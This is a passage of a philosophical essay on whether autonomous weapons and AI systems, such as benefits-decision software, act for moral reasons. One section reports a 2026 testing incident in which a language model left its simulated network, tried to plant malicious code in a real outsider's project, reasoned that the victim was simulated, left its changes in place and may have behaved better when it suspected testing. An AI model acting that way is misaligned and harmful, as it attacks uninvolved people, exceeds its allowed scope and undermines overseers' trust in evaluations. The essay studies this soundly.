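Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, argues that the objection leads to absurdity. He imagines countries that settle their wars by sending only machines to fight in an empty zone, so that nobody is hurt. He thinks such a war must be permissible, but that the objection still condemns it because the machines don't act for the right reasons. He concludes that we should reject the objection. But a pro tanto reason can count against something that is permissible overall. Besides, the requirement to act for the right reasons covers decisions about people's lives, and nobody in Madock's war decides whether to kill anyone.

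Driverless cars are a harder test. A car might have to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting another, and, like an autonomous weapon, it would not act for moral reasons. Dombrovszki says that Purves and his co-authors reply that cars have a peaceful purpose, so killing is not part of their normal operation, and that such choices arise rarely for cars but constantly for weapons.

Dombrovszki finds this unconvincing. Enemy soldiers are legitimate targets in a just war, so he thinks we should count only the civilians each machine kills by accident, and by that measure he sees little difference between weapons and cars. But the sociopathic soldier also kills only legitimate targets, so this reply seems to miss the point of the example. Dombrovszki also says that armies want machines without a moral sense, so the likeness to a sociopath is deliberate. That is probably true, but a state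 could also recruit sociopaths deliberately, and doing so on purpose would not remove the objection to using them.

Purves and his co-authors are willing to accept that their objection covers self-driving cars. A car's advantage over human drivers comes from seeing more and reacting faster, and this could justify using it even though it does not act for the right reasons. But if the objection covers cars, they lose the special objection to weapons they had hoped for and are left with a general reason against automating any grave moral decision, which is stronger where such decisions are frequent.

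The argument is also relevant outside war. Jenkins and Purves note in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016) that the decisions people may hand over to machines include how to distribute benefits and burdens. A benefits agency makes such decisions every day, though they are not usually life-and-death ones.

### The moral room

One reply is that a machine could at least behave as though it had moral duties. The philosopher Linda Eggert discusses this idea using the "moral room", Mahi Hardalupas's version of John Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written replies satisfy Chinese speakers. In the moral room, the person receives moral problems and uses a moral rulebook to produce decisions. An autonomous weapon might similarly act as if it knew that civilians have a right not to be attacked.

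Eggert is not satisfied with this, because she thinks that complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires while knowing what else one could have done. The weapon might behave faultlessly, but it would not be complying with a duty, just as the man in Searle's room is not speaking Chinese.

Eggert calls what is missing "moral receptiveness", which she says has at least three parts. The first is perceiving the moral features of a situation as moral features. The second is reasoning about them, which includes weighing conflicting values and coping with new situations without having been trained for them. The third is wanting to get the decision right and being troubled by the thought of getting it wrong. Eggert believes that some decisions ought to be difficult. If a driver can save five people only by letting a sixth die, the sixth death is a real loss even when the choice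 is correct, and someone who felt nothing about it would have missed part of the situation.

If technical progress produces software that reliably picks out the morally important facts and gives a sound argument about them, a critic could say that it has the first two of the three parts, or something near enough. It is much harder to say that it has the third, caring. Caring is also what the sociopathic soldier most clearly lacks. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths fail to understand moral considerations or understand them but are not moved by them.

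Eggert argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgments only to those capable of wanting to do the right thing. She says this is why we would not appoint psychopaths as judges in criminal courts, and why parents must bring up their children to be capable of compassion. She leaves open exactly which decisions this covers. It probably covers criminal sentencing but not sorting recycling. A disability claim falls somewhere in between, and is probably closer to sentencing when the caseworker has to judge how badly an illness limits someone's life.

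### Dangerous soldiers

We may object to the two soldiers simply because they are dangerous. A man who hates the enemy's race might kill prisoners when his officers are not looking, and a man who feels nothing for his victims might commit a massacre if someone ordered it. A psychopathic judge might take bribes. If that danger explains our unease, we can learn nothing from these cases about a machine known to be reliable.

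Purves and his co-authors can answer that they have ruled the danger out, since both soldiers obey the rules of war. Madock writes that the sociopath kills "indiscriminately", but in the original case he does the opposite. Still, it is hard to feel safe about such a man just because a philosopher stipulates that he obeys the rules, since our reactions to people like him come from a world in which they often are dangerous.

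A better test is to look back after the danger has passed. Suppose the war is over, both soldiers have died, and historians have established that neither ever broke a rule. One man's family learns that the racist soldier killed him out of hatred, and another man's family learns that the sociopath killed him without feeling anything. The first family has surely learned something terrible about the death, even though it was lawful and nobody is still at risk. The second family may be distressed too, but it is less clear that they have discovered a wrong, since many ordinary soldiers probably feel very little when they fire at a distant position.

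So the danger does not explain everything, and the racist soldier's case shows that motives matter. But the machine resembles the sociopath, whose case is weaker evidence for this.

### Motive and permissibility

Even if the racist soldier's hatred matters, it may not make his killings impermissible. Many philosophers think a person's motives affect how we should judge her, but not what she may do. They often discuss two bomber pilots. The tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die. The terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. On the traditional view, this difference in intention can make one bombing permissible and the other wrong, even if the same number of people die. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Scanlon rejected that view. A pilot who wonders whether she may drop her bombs needs to know what they will hit and what good it will do,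 and it would be strange to tell her to examine her own motives first. Purves and his co-authors take their account of reasons from Scanlon, who would therefore probably not accept how they use it.

They hold that a right intention is necessary for acting rightly, though not sufficient. In one of their examples, taken from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, a man gives Mary flowers. If he wants to cheer her up, he acts generously, and if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous, he acts spitefully. The example shows that a motive can change the value of an action, but not that it can change whether the action is permissible, since the spiteful man is presumably still allowed to give Mary flowers.

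A better answer is to drop the claim about each killing and consider the decision to send the killer. A psychopathic judge might pass a correct sentence that the prison service may carry out, yet the minister who appointed him, knowing he was a psychopath, may have acted wrongly. Similarly, a weapon might do only what a good soldier would have done, and there could still be a reason not to deploy it. Eggert's proposed duty to entrust moral judgments only to those who can care about them is one such reason.

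This answer avoids the dispute about the bombers, but somebody who denies that the duty exists will ask what it protects if the decisions would be the same anyway. Eggert's comparison with judges appeals to a widely shared conviction but does not fully explain it. Purves and Jenkins, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later recognised the difficulty. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they and Skerker write that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant.

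Judging acts by their motives can even make machines look better than people. Eggert considers the case in which someone could save five people by pushing a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley. Most people think pushing him is wrong, partly because it uses him as a means. If some of the wrongness comes from the attitude of the person who pushes, and a robot has no attitudes, the push might be less objectionable when a robot does it. It would be odd if automating a wrong act could make it permissible.

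Brian Talbot, Jenkins and Purves took up this problem in a 2017 chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0*. According to The Philosophers' Magazine, they start from the premise that robots are not moral agents. They infer that moral constraints, such as the one against using people as means, do not apply to what robots do, so a robot should do whatever has the best results, even if people should not behave this way. But the constraints still apply to the people who build robots, so it can be wrong to build a robot that would push the man. The builders may also be unsure which moral theory is true, and Talbot and his co-authors argue that this uncertainty can permit or even require builders to make a robot that follows a theory they think is false.

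This differs considerably from what Purves and Jenkins held in 2015. They had said that a weapon without moral judgment would make moral mistakes, and had treated its lack of right reasons as a defect in how it kills. On the later view, a machine's behaviour can have better or worse results, but the machine cannot do wrong. Any wrong is done by the people who made or sent it, so we need to ask about their reasons.

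### The deployer's reasons

Those people's reasons may be the only ones needed. Susanne Burri argues that an autonomous weapon does not have to be a sophisticated moral thinker. She says, in a passage quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, that it is enough if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. Dombrovszki similarly thinks that right intention may be required only of commanders, since soldiers act under their orders. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects both of the 2015 objections and denies that such weapons are problematic in principle. Part of the disagreement is about whether a weapon makes decisions or is only a tool that carries out other people's decisions.

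Purves and his co-authors use the example of a sociopathic soldier to give a good reply to the view that the commanders' reasons are enough. The soldier's country has a just cause, and his commanders may have excellent reasons for every order they give. If their reasons were enough, we should not worry about sending him. Purves and his co-authors make a similar point about police officers, whose intentions we care about even when they act in an official role. An officer who arrests the right man because she dislikes his religion has a bad motive, even if her chief has a good one.

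The reply is weaker when the commander has decided almost everything herself. If she has identified a column of tanks and sends a missile that can steer itself towards them, her reasons for attacking apply to each tank it hits. If she instead sends a weapon to patrol a city for a month and attack any fighters it finds, she has reasons for the patrol, but neither she nor anyone else has considered the man it kills on the twentieth day. The reasons gap is therefore more serious when the deployer leaves more to the machine.

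Benefit decisions vary in the same way. If a law denies a benefit to anyone with savings above a fixed sum, the legislators have already decided how to treat people with large savings, and software that checks a bank balance only applies their decision. The legislators also had reasons for asking whether a claimant's pain is bad enough to stop her working, but they did not decide the answer in her case.

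### Officials who follow rules

Many human officials do not weigh moral reasons either. A caseworker who checks savings against a limit may have no opinion on whether the limit is fair, and her managers may forbid her to act on one. If her decisions are acceptable, one might ask why a machine's are not. The sociopathic soldier makes this question harder to answer, because he also follows orders very well.

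But someone who follows a rule can still act for a reason. Joseph Raz argued that rules give people reasons to set aside considerations they would otherwise weigh. A caseworker may apply the savings limit because she thinks that parliament had the authority to set it and that claimants should be able to rely on equal treatment. These are moral reasons, even though she never asks whether this claimant deserves the money. If the caseworker notices that the savings are compensation the claimant is holding for her injured son, she can also stop and ask a supervisor whether the rule was meant for such a case.

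This is a good answer for conscientious caseworkers, but it doesn't help much with the bored caseworker who refuses claims because the software recommends it and it is nearly lunchtime. Her reasons are no better than the sociopath's. A defender of the argument could say that she is capable of caring and might do so if she noticed something unusual. But if she never does, that capacity does little for the claimants.

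Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is free of harmful emotions. He says decades of psychological research show that no such person exists. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may act for the wrong ones, which a machine cannot do. He concludes that it is morally better to send the machine, and that only ideal soldiers would be preferable to it because of their reasons alone.

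Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose that one soldier in ten kills out of hatred, that the other nine kill for the right reasons, and that killing out of hatred is five times as bad as killing for no reason. If the defect in killing for no reason counts as one unit, ten killings by soldiers total five units, and ten killings by machines, which kill for no reason, total ten. The machines are preferable only if killing out of hatred is more than ten times as bad as killing for no reason, or if killing for no reason isn't bad at all. The numbers are artificial, but the example shows that imperfect soldiers can still be preferable to machines. Someone who disagrees has to argue that there is little or nothing wrong with killing for no reason.

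Eggert replies to complaints like Heller's that we do not trust every human being with grave moral decisions. We reject psychopaths as judges, and if some judges are callous, we should choose judges more carefully. This seems right for criminal courts, where governments can be selective and each case gets some attention. But an agency with hundreds of thousands of claims to decide may have to choose between software and tired caseworkers with a few minutes for each file. The claimant who can walk fifty metres but not do it again the next day needs someone with enough time to notice this.

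## Whether AI systems can respond to moral reasons

The argument for a reasons gap assumes that machines do not act for moral reasons. Language models can now discuss almost any moral problem, so this assumption needs testing. It is easy to test the wrong ability, because a machine might be able to do what moral reasons support, state those reasons, act because of them, or understand why they count, without being able to do all four.

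Even a simple device can do what the reasons support. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, describe a toaster that lights up to warn people when it is too hot to touch. There is a good reason to warn them, but that reason is not why the toaster lights up.

A language model can also state reasons. Suppose it approves the claim of the woman who can walk fifty metres but then has to spend the next day in bed. Its letter correctly explains that the rule was not meant for people like her, but the model might have approved the claim because of an irrelevant phrase in her file and produced the explanation afterwards.

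If the model acted on the reason, her day in bed made the difference by counting in her favour. Semler divides the capacity to respond to moral reasons into three parts. In her example, Aleks's quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice that someone would get hurt, treat this as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. People can have one part without another. For example, a man may know that causing pain is a reason against doing something, but often fail to notice pain because he finds faces hard to read.

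Someone could do all this by following a moral rulebook, without understanding why the reasons count. Semler borrows tests for understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. A caseworker who understands the walking rule would see that it also fails a claimant who can climb the stairs once but not again that week.

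### Moral zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain. Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". She argues that because they feel nothing, they can neither respond to moral reasons nor govern themselves.

In the passages that Semler quotes, Véliz argues that when we think about doing something, we imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this motivates us to do it or not. On her account, a being that had never felt pleasure or pain could record that an act hurts people, but it could not "feel the pull" of that fact. She thinks we can sympathise with other people without having felt every kind of pain, as long as we have some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

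Psychopaths feel pain, so feeling pain is not sufficient for caring about other people's pain. Véliz needs only the claim that feeling pain is necessary. Her description fits much of ordinary moral life, but describing how people are usually moved does not show that nothing could be moved in another way.

### Moral agency without feeling

Semler argues that there is another way. She considers four capacities that moral agency seems to require and asks whether each one needs consciousness.

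On the standard theory, to act is to do something because of one's beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn packs her passport when she flies to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything. A desire doesn't have to involve feeling either, though it seems more likely to than a belief. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard with, and not feel any desire for it. Most philosophers now define a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action.

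A moral agent must also have moral concepts, and pain is a hard case for Semler. She grants that a being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept. Such a being could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, and she thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He compares a being without moral emotions to a blind person who can measure the frequency of light but cannot fully grasp what "red" means. Semler replies that it would be odd to say a blind person has no concept of red, since blind people can learn that others find blue calming, and even why.

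Semler argues that responding to moral reasons requires getting the morally relevant information, but not getting it in any particular way. We often notice suffering because we feel something, but we can also learn about it from a report. If an agent helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right, it has acted for a moral reason. Feelings can also interfere with acting well. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because they do not become frightened or frustrated.

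Véliz's view is most attractive when applied to understanding, because it is natural to think that nobody really understands cruelty without knowing what it is like to be hurt. But Semler points out that we constantly understand wrongs we have not experienced. A person who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. Having had a milder experience may not help much either. Someone with depression could fairly object to a friend who claimed to understand it because she had once been sad.

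Véliz can answer that all these people have felt something. Semler accepts that her examples do not rule this out, and that her claim is partly speculative because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She says her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt a little pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality. The second demand seems hard to meet, because it is unclear how having stubbed a toe would help someone understand what is wrong with broken promises or unfair trials.

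Semler is less convincing about caring. Her nonconscious agent can desire that other people are well off, but by "desire" she means a state that plays a certain role in producing action. The agent cares if caring is no more than this, but probably doesn't if caring includes being troubled by the thought of a mistake, as Eggert suggested. So the dispute is partly about which kind of caring a decision requires. Purves and his co-authors cannot simply assume that it requires feeling, because they used Scanlon's and Schroeder's accounts of taking something as a reason, and neither makes feeling a condition. Semler allows that some decisions, perhaps criminal sentences, ought to be made by a conscious agent, but thinks each case needs its own argument.

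### Existing systems

None of this implies that any existing system is a moral agent. In her doctoral thesis, Semler examined language models and systems that learn by trial and error, and concluded that they could not act intentionally because they had no mental states. On one theory, having beliefs means behaving in ways that beliefs would best explain, while on another it means having the right internal representations. She argued that the systems of early 2025 met neither standard.

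Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which continuously adjusts to its surroundings to survive. In their view, a language model only optimises an objective set by its designers and cannot learn from events as they happen. They also compare current systems to people brought up under oppression, because others have imposed values on them that they cannot revise. But they do not rule out that future systems could have limited moral agency without consciousness if they combine learning with explicit ethical principles.

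Their description of current systems already looks dated. Language models now work on a single task for hundreds of steps and try another approach when one fails. The models' goals come from outside, but a bacterium did not choose to pursue survival either. The bacterium dies if it fails, while the model loses nothing. That difference may be important, but whether it bears on agency depends on how we define agency.

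Graff, in *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), argues that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life", Wittgenstein's term. Graff also thinks they lack the unwritten skill of seeing what matters in a situation, so we cannot trust them to behave well across a wide range of cases, though they might do so in limited areas. Unusual cases also arise in benefits decisions, as with the claimant who can walk fifty metres, so these decisions may not be one of those areas.

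Philosophers also disagree about whether we may explain what a system did by citing its own reasons. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an output by the system's practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. Graff replies that, on the main accounts of motivating reasons, AI systems have none, so such explanations mislead people.

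Suppose an official tells a claimant that the software refused her claim because she can walk fifty metres. If a different answer about her walking would have changed the result, the explanation is true and useful, because she now knows what to challenge. That may be all she wants from an explanation. But the same explanation could be true of a program that only compares two numbers, so it is no evidence that the software took her walking to count against her claim in the way a caseworker would.

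### What models write about moral problems

Semler begins her thesis with TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and gets on with people, but whose inner workings nobody understands. We would have to judge from TJ's behaviour whether it was a moral agent, and then decide whether we would change our minds if its brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. Language model researchers are in a similar position, and most have started by studying what the models write.

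Many tests ask whether a model reaches the same moral verdicts as most people. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that such tests measure how well a model predicts those verdicts. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that multiplication always makes numbers larger. The researchers instead asked models to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, say how important each one is, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgment, and identify any further information that would help.

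In the first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public responded to twelve short moral problems from published research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The differences were modest. GPT-4o's score for picking out the relevant features means that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

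Published problems are flawed tests because they may have been in the models' training data and because their writers have already removed most of the irrelevant details. A person who comes across someone injured in the street also sees the weather and the victim's clothes, and has to know which facts matter. The second experiment therefore used twelve unpublished stories that mixed important facts with irrelevant details, and the researchers removed morally loaded words from them. A group of professional philosophers also answered, and 586 people judged the results.

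Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score that means assessors would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. It and one other model were also worse at weighing the features. The models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did. The philosophers did no better than the public on any measure.

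This is limited evidence that identifying what matters is harder for machines than reasoning about it afterwards. Kilov and colleagues chose the best human answer to each problem, which made the comparison harder for the models, and assessors may have reacted to style. Three of the six models did about as well as people even on the new stories. All six are now old, and later models may do better.

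A larger limitation is that the experiments tested only the stating of reasons. Kilov and colleagues define moral competence as an ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but their study did not require anyone to act. Haas and colleagues (2026) use the term for the capacity to produce acceptable answers for morally appropriate reasons. They warn of a "facsimile problem", which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the risk that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term also implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

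### What a model did

Evidence about conduct comes from an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model had to obtain a piece of data from a simulated network, but it went outside the network and tried to plant malicious code in a software project belonging to a real person uninvolved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

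During the incident, the model described the person as a simulated character. It may therefore have made a factual mistake, like a soldier who takes a farm tool for a rifle. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

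Once the summary contained about four of these additions, the model more often than not answered that an attack would harm someone and was outside its task. But the additions did not make it attack less, and with all sixteen it continued in every run. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The experiment comes close to the right test of whether a system responds to moral reasons, because the researchers varied the morally important fact and watched what the model did. In this setting, Mythos 5's behavior did not visibly change when a real person would suffer, but it changed a lot in response to a prohibition. The sociopathic soldier, who loves following orders and is unmoved by his victims, would behave in much the same way.

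The model's written reasoning complicates the comparison with a sociopath, because it often included arguments that the person was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues identified fifteen kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked about this, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial, although the date was correct. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. A sociopath would not need to persuade himself that his victims were imaginary, but a model could learn to produce such arguments without having anything like a conscience.

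Other models behaved similarly, to varying degrees. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. When models did stop, they usually left in place what they had already done to the project, whereas we would expect someone who had just realised that a stranger was in danger to undo it.

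Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four others did so in 8 per cent or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did equally well, but their scores don't show that they gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5's written reasoning mostly referred to harm or to the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly referred to practical obstacles. The difference matters because someone who is stopped only by an obstacle might act differently without it. A burglar who leaves a house alone because the door is locked has done what morality requires, but he might break in if it were unlocked.

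Even the better reasons may be misleading. More recent Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. They may have improved, or they may behave better when they think someone is checking. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the people were real. All of this evidence relies on what the models write about themselves, which may not be what drives their behaviour.

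### Knowing better

A model that condemns an act and then does it may still be able to respond to moral reasons. People also often do what they condemn. A man who has had four drinks can say that driving home would put others at risk, and then drive home. We blame him because we think he could have acted on what he knew. Philosophers have discussed such weakness of will since Plato and Aristotle, and few think it shows that the person was never a moral agent.

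John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built this into their theory of responsibility. They distinguish receptivity to reasons (recognising them) from reactivity (acting on them). Their theory requires a fairly reliable, intelligible pattern of recognising reasons, including some moral ones, but only a weak ability to react to them. It is enough that someone would have acted differently given some strong enough reason. Mythos 5 does better by this standard than one might expect, since it often recognised the harm when asked and usually stopped when told to.

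But the model differs from the drunk driver, who knows about the danger while he is turning the key. The model gave its verdict in one run and attacked in another, and the question may have prompted it to consider the harm. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. In the rest, a better comparison might be a person so absorbed in a task that she never thinks about who will suffer, though she would see it at once if a colleague asked. We would call her failure to notice thoughtlessness.

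We also know much more about the driver. He has probably taken a taxi on other nights because he was worried about hurting someone, and he may feel terrible in the morning. This is why we treat his drive home as a lapse. We would need similar evidence that the model sometimes holds back because of the harm it could cause before treating its conduct as a lapse too. The wider test provides little such evidence for Mythos 5, which mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back. It provides more for some later models, though it is unclear whether they knew they were being tested.

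The difference between what models say about moral problems and what they do does not settle whether a model can act for moral reasons, but it weakens the common argument that models can because they give good answers. A model could do very well on every problem that Kilov and colleagues set and still ignore the same considerations during a long task. If a benefits agency questioned its software about fairness, it would learn little about how the software decides claims.

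### What is left of the 2015 argument

The 2015 description of a machine that works from written rules does not fit today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text and from further training. Nobody wrote the rules by which they distinguish a cruel joke from a kind one. The description still fits much ordinary software, such as a program that checks claimants' savings against a limit.

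One idea behind the claim about rules still has support. McDowell thought that a good person sees what a situation calls for, and Graff and the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues both suggest that this is difficult for machines. But this is now a claim about how well particular systems perform, which new systems can prove wrong, so it no longer supports a conclusion about every future machine.

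The objection that machines do not act for the right reasons also still holds, but for fewer systems. It clearly applies to simple weapons and fixed-rule software. It seems to apply to Mythos 5 in the circumstances the institute studied, where the presence of a real victim changed nothing. For other current models the question is open, and the answer may vary by task, as it does with people. Anyone who relies on a reasons gap now has to specify the system and what it would be deciding.

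The agency could investigate its own software the way the institute investigated Mythos 5. It could prepare pairs of files that are identical except that in one the claimant has to stay in bed the day after a walk, and compare the decisions while ignoring the letters. If the decisions never differ, her day in bed does not affect them, however well the software writes about such cases. If they do differ, the software might be treating her exhaustion as a reason to help her, or only responding to a phrase that tends to appear in successful claims. To help tell which, the agency could describe the same exhaustion in words the software is unlikely to have encountered in a claim before. Caseworkers could be tested in the same way, though few agencies have ever done so.

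## Respect for people targeted by autonomous weapons

Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers without warning, and often in horrible ways, so it is not obvious what respect for the enemy would require. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, finds the appeal to dignity "almost bizarre", because armies have never thought they owed their enemies a dignified death. But Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, quoted in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), think that programming a robot to kill a human being treats a rational being as a mere object. People who appeal to dignity usually have this kind of objection in mind, rather than a complaint about how the death feels.

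The complaint that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they target could rest on several arguments. Whoever decides to kill may owe the target some recognition, which a machine cannot give. Soldiers may have accepted that other soldiers will try to kill them, but not that machines will. Or sending a robot to kill may express contempt because people generally understand it that way. A reply that refutes one of these arguments may not refute the others.

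### Recognising the target

The argument about recognition draws on Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel held that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to someone must express an attitude to him as a person, not just to the situation he is part of. Sparrow's 2016 article *Robots and Respect* uses this idea to explain the rule against attacking civilians. A soldier who checks whether a man is a combatant accepts that the man might have a right to be left alone, and so treats him as a person. If an autonomous weapon selects the man, nobody makes this check. Sparrow writes that in some sense no one decides whether the target should live or die, which seems disrespectful however accurate the weapon is.

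Skerker and colleagues instead think Nagel cared mainly about the basis on which an attacker picks a target. Attacking a man because he became a soldier responds to something he chose to do, whereas attacking him because of his ethnicity does not. A weapon that attacked only armed soldiers could meet that standard. But Nagel also wanted the attack to express an attitude towards the target. A weapon without attitudes can't do this, so the attitude would have to come from the commander.

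Sparrow takes seriously the reply that an officer who deploys a robot can still respect the people it kills. If the robot is not a moral agent, we can think of it as a tool the officer uses to kill. She doesn't know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates, and a mine kills whoever triggers it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with a robot. In their response to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

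*Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) compares autonomous weapons with artillery. When a gunner fires a shell at enemy positions, it may kill any of the soldiers there or none, and often the only explanation for a particular death is that the man was a soldier in the wrong place. An officer who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers has likewise decided that it may kill them, and the machine only selects which ones to attack. A critic might answer that the gunner at least understands what death is, but Leveringhaus doubts that killing in war as we know it reflects that understanding. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flying at 15,000 feet bombed coordinates without seeing their targets, and he finds it hard to believe that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life.

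The comparison with artillery defeats the argument about recognition when an officer sends a weapon to a small area for a short time, because she has considered the people there in much the same way as a gunner has. It works less well for a weapon that patrols a city for a month. Unlike a shell, that weapon has to distinguish fighters from everyone else, and Sparrow thinks a person shows respect by making this judgment. A landmine is closer to the patrolling weapon, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they kill civilians.

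C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, argues in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge) that commanders might instead show respect by choosing the more careful weapon. He borrows a principle from Arthur Applbaum, who holds that if a rule sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages her, people who follow it are acting for her sake. Pfaff thinks autonomous weapons could satisfy this principle if they were more precise than soldiers and never killed out of rage or fatigue. This is plausible for civilians, but an accurate weapon disadvantages an enemy soldier whom a tired gunner would have missed, even if it is also better at detecting that he wants to surrender.

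### Mercy

A soldier can also decide not to kill someone he is permitted to kill. A sniper who sees an enemy washing in a river might let him go. Pfaff thinks machines cannot do this, because they cannot imagine themselves in another person's position and find a reason to hold back. Leveringhaus similarly argues that soldiers have often failed to attack the enemy even under orders, but that a weapon that has selected a man will attack him, and nobody can change the decision.

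The man in the river has no right to mercy, and Leveringhaus doesn't claim otherwise. Leveringhaus thinks killing can be permissible without being desirable, and that replacing a person who might have relented is a loss, though saving enough lives could outweigh it. Someone might go further and say that the target has a claim to a decider who *could* spare him, even though he has no claim to be spared. But a gunner who cannot see the enemy can't choose to spare a particular man either. Leveringhaus accepts that his argument makes some established weapons look worse than people commonly assume.

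The freedom that allows one soldier to spare a bather also allows another to shoot a prisoner out of revenge. A commander could also show some restraint in advance by setting the weapon not to attack anyone who is unarmed and washing. This would be real mercy on her part, but it would cover only the situations she had thought of.

### What soldiers accept from one another

Leveringhaus assumes that enemy soldiers have no claim against being attacked, but Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers have given up that claim only against human attackers.

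They start from the moral equality of combatants. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Barry and Christie define this as the doctrine that soldiers on either side of a war have equal moral status as long as they follow the rules on how to fight. It applies even if one side's cause is unjust.

Skerker and colleagues explain this equality by comparing soldiers with the police. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, which includes giving up certain rights to the officials who work in them. So an officer who properly arrests a suspect does not wrong her, even if she is a tourist in another country. On this view, people who enlist give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and in return may attack those soldiers. This agreement is a model of what the role involves, and soldiers don't actually sign it. It does not extend to terrorists, who still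 wrong the soldiers they kill.

The case against autonomous weapons then runs as follows:

1. Only someone who can have duties can hold a permission to kill.
2. Having duties requires an appreciation of the value of human life, which a machine lacks because it cannot fear death or care about projects of its own.
3. An officer cannot pass her permission on to something that could not hold it.

An officer who sends an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the agreement, and the soldiers it attacks may reasonably resent her. Skerker and colleagues compare her to an accountant who is allowed to read a client's papers but sends them to another firm, and to an executive who hands a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

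The comparison with artillery does not defeat this argument, because a gunner can have duties and he, not the shell, does the targeting. Many soldiers kill thoughtlessly or for bad reasons, which was a difficulty for the 2015 argument about acting for the right reasons. This argument avoids that problem because Skerker and colleagues require only that the killer be capable of acting for moral reasons.

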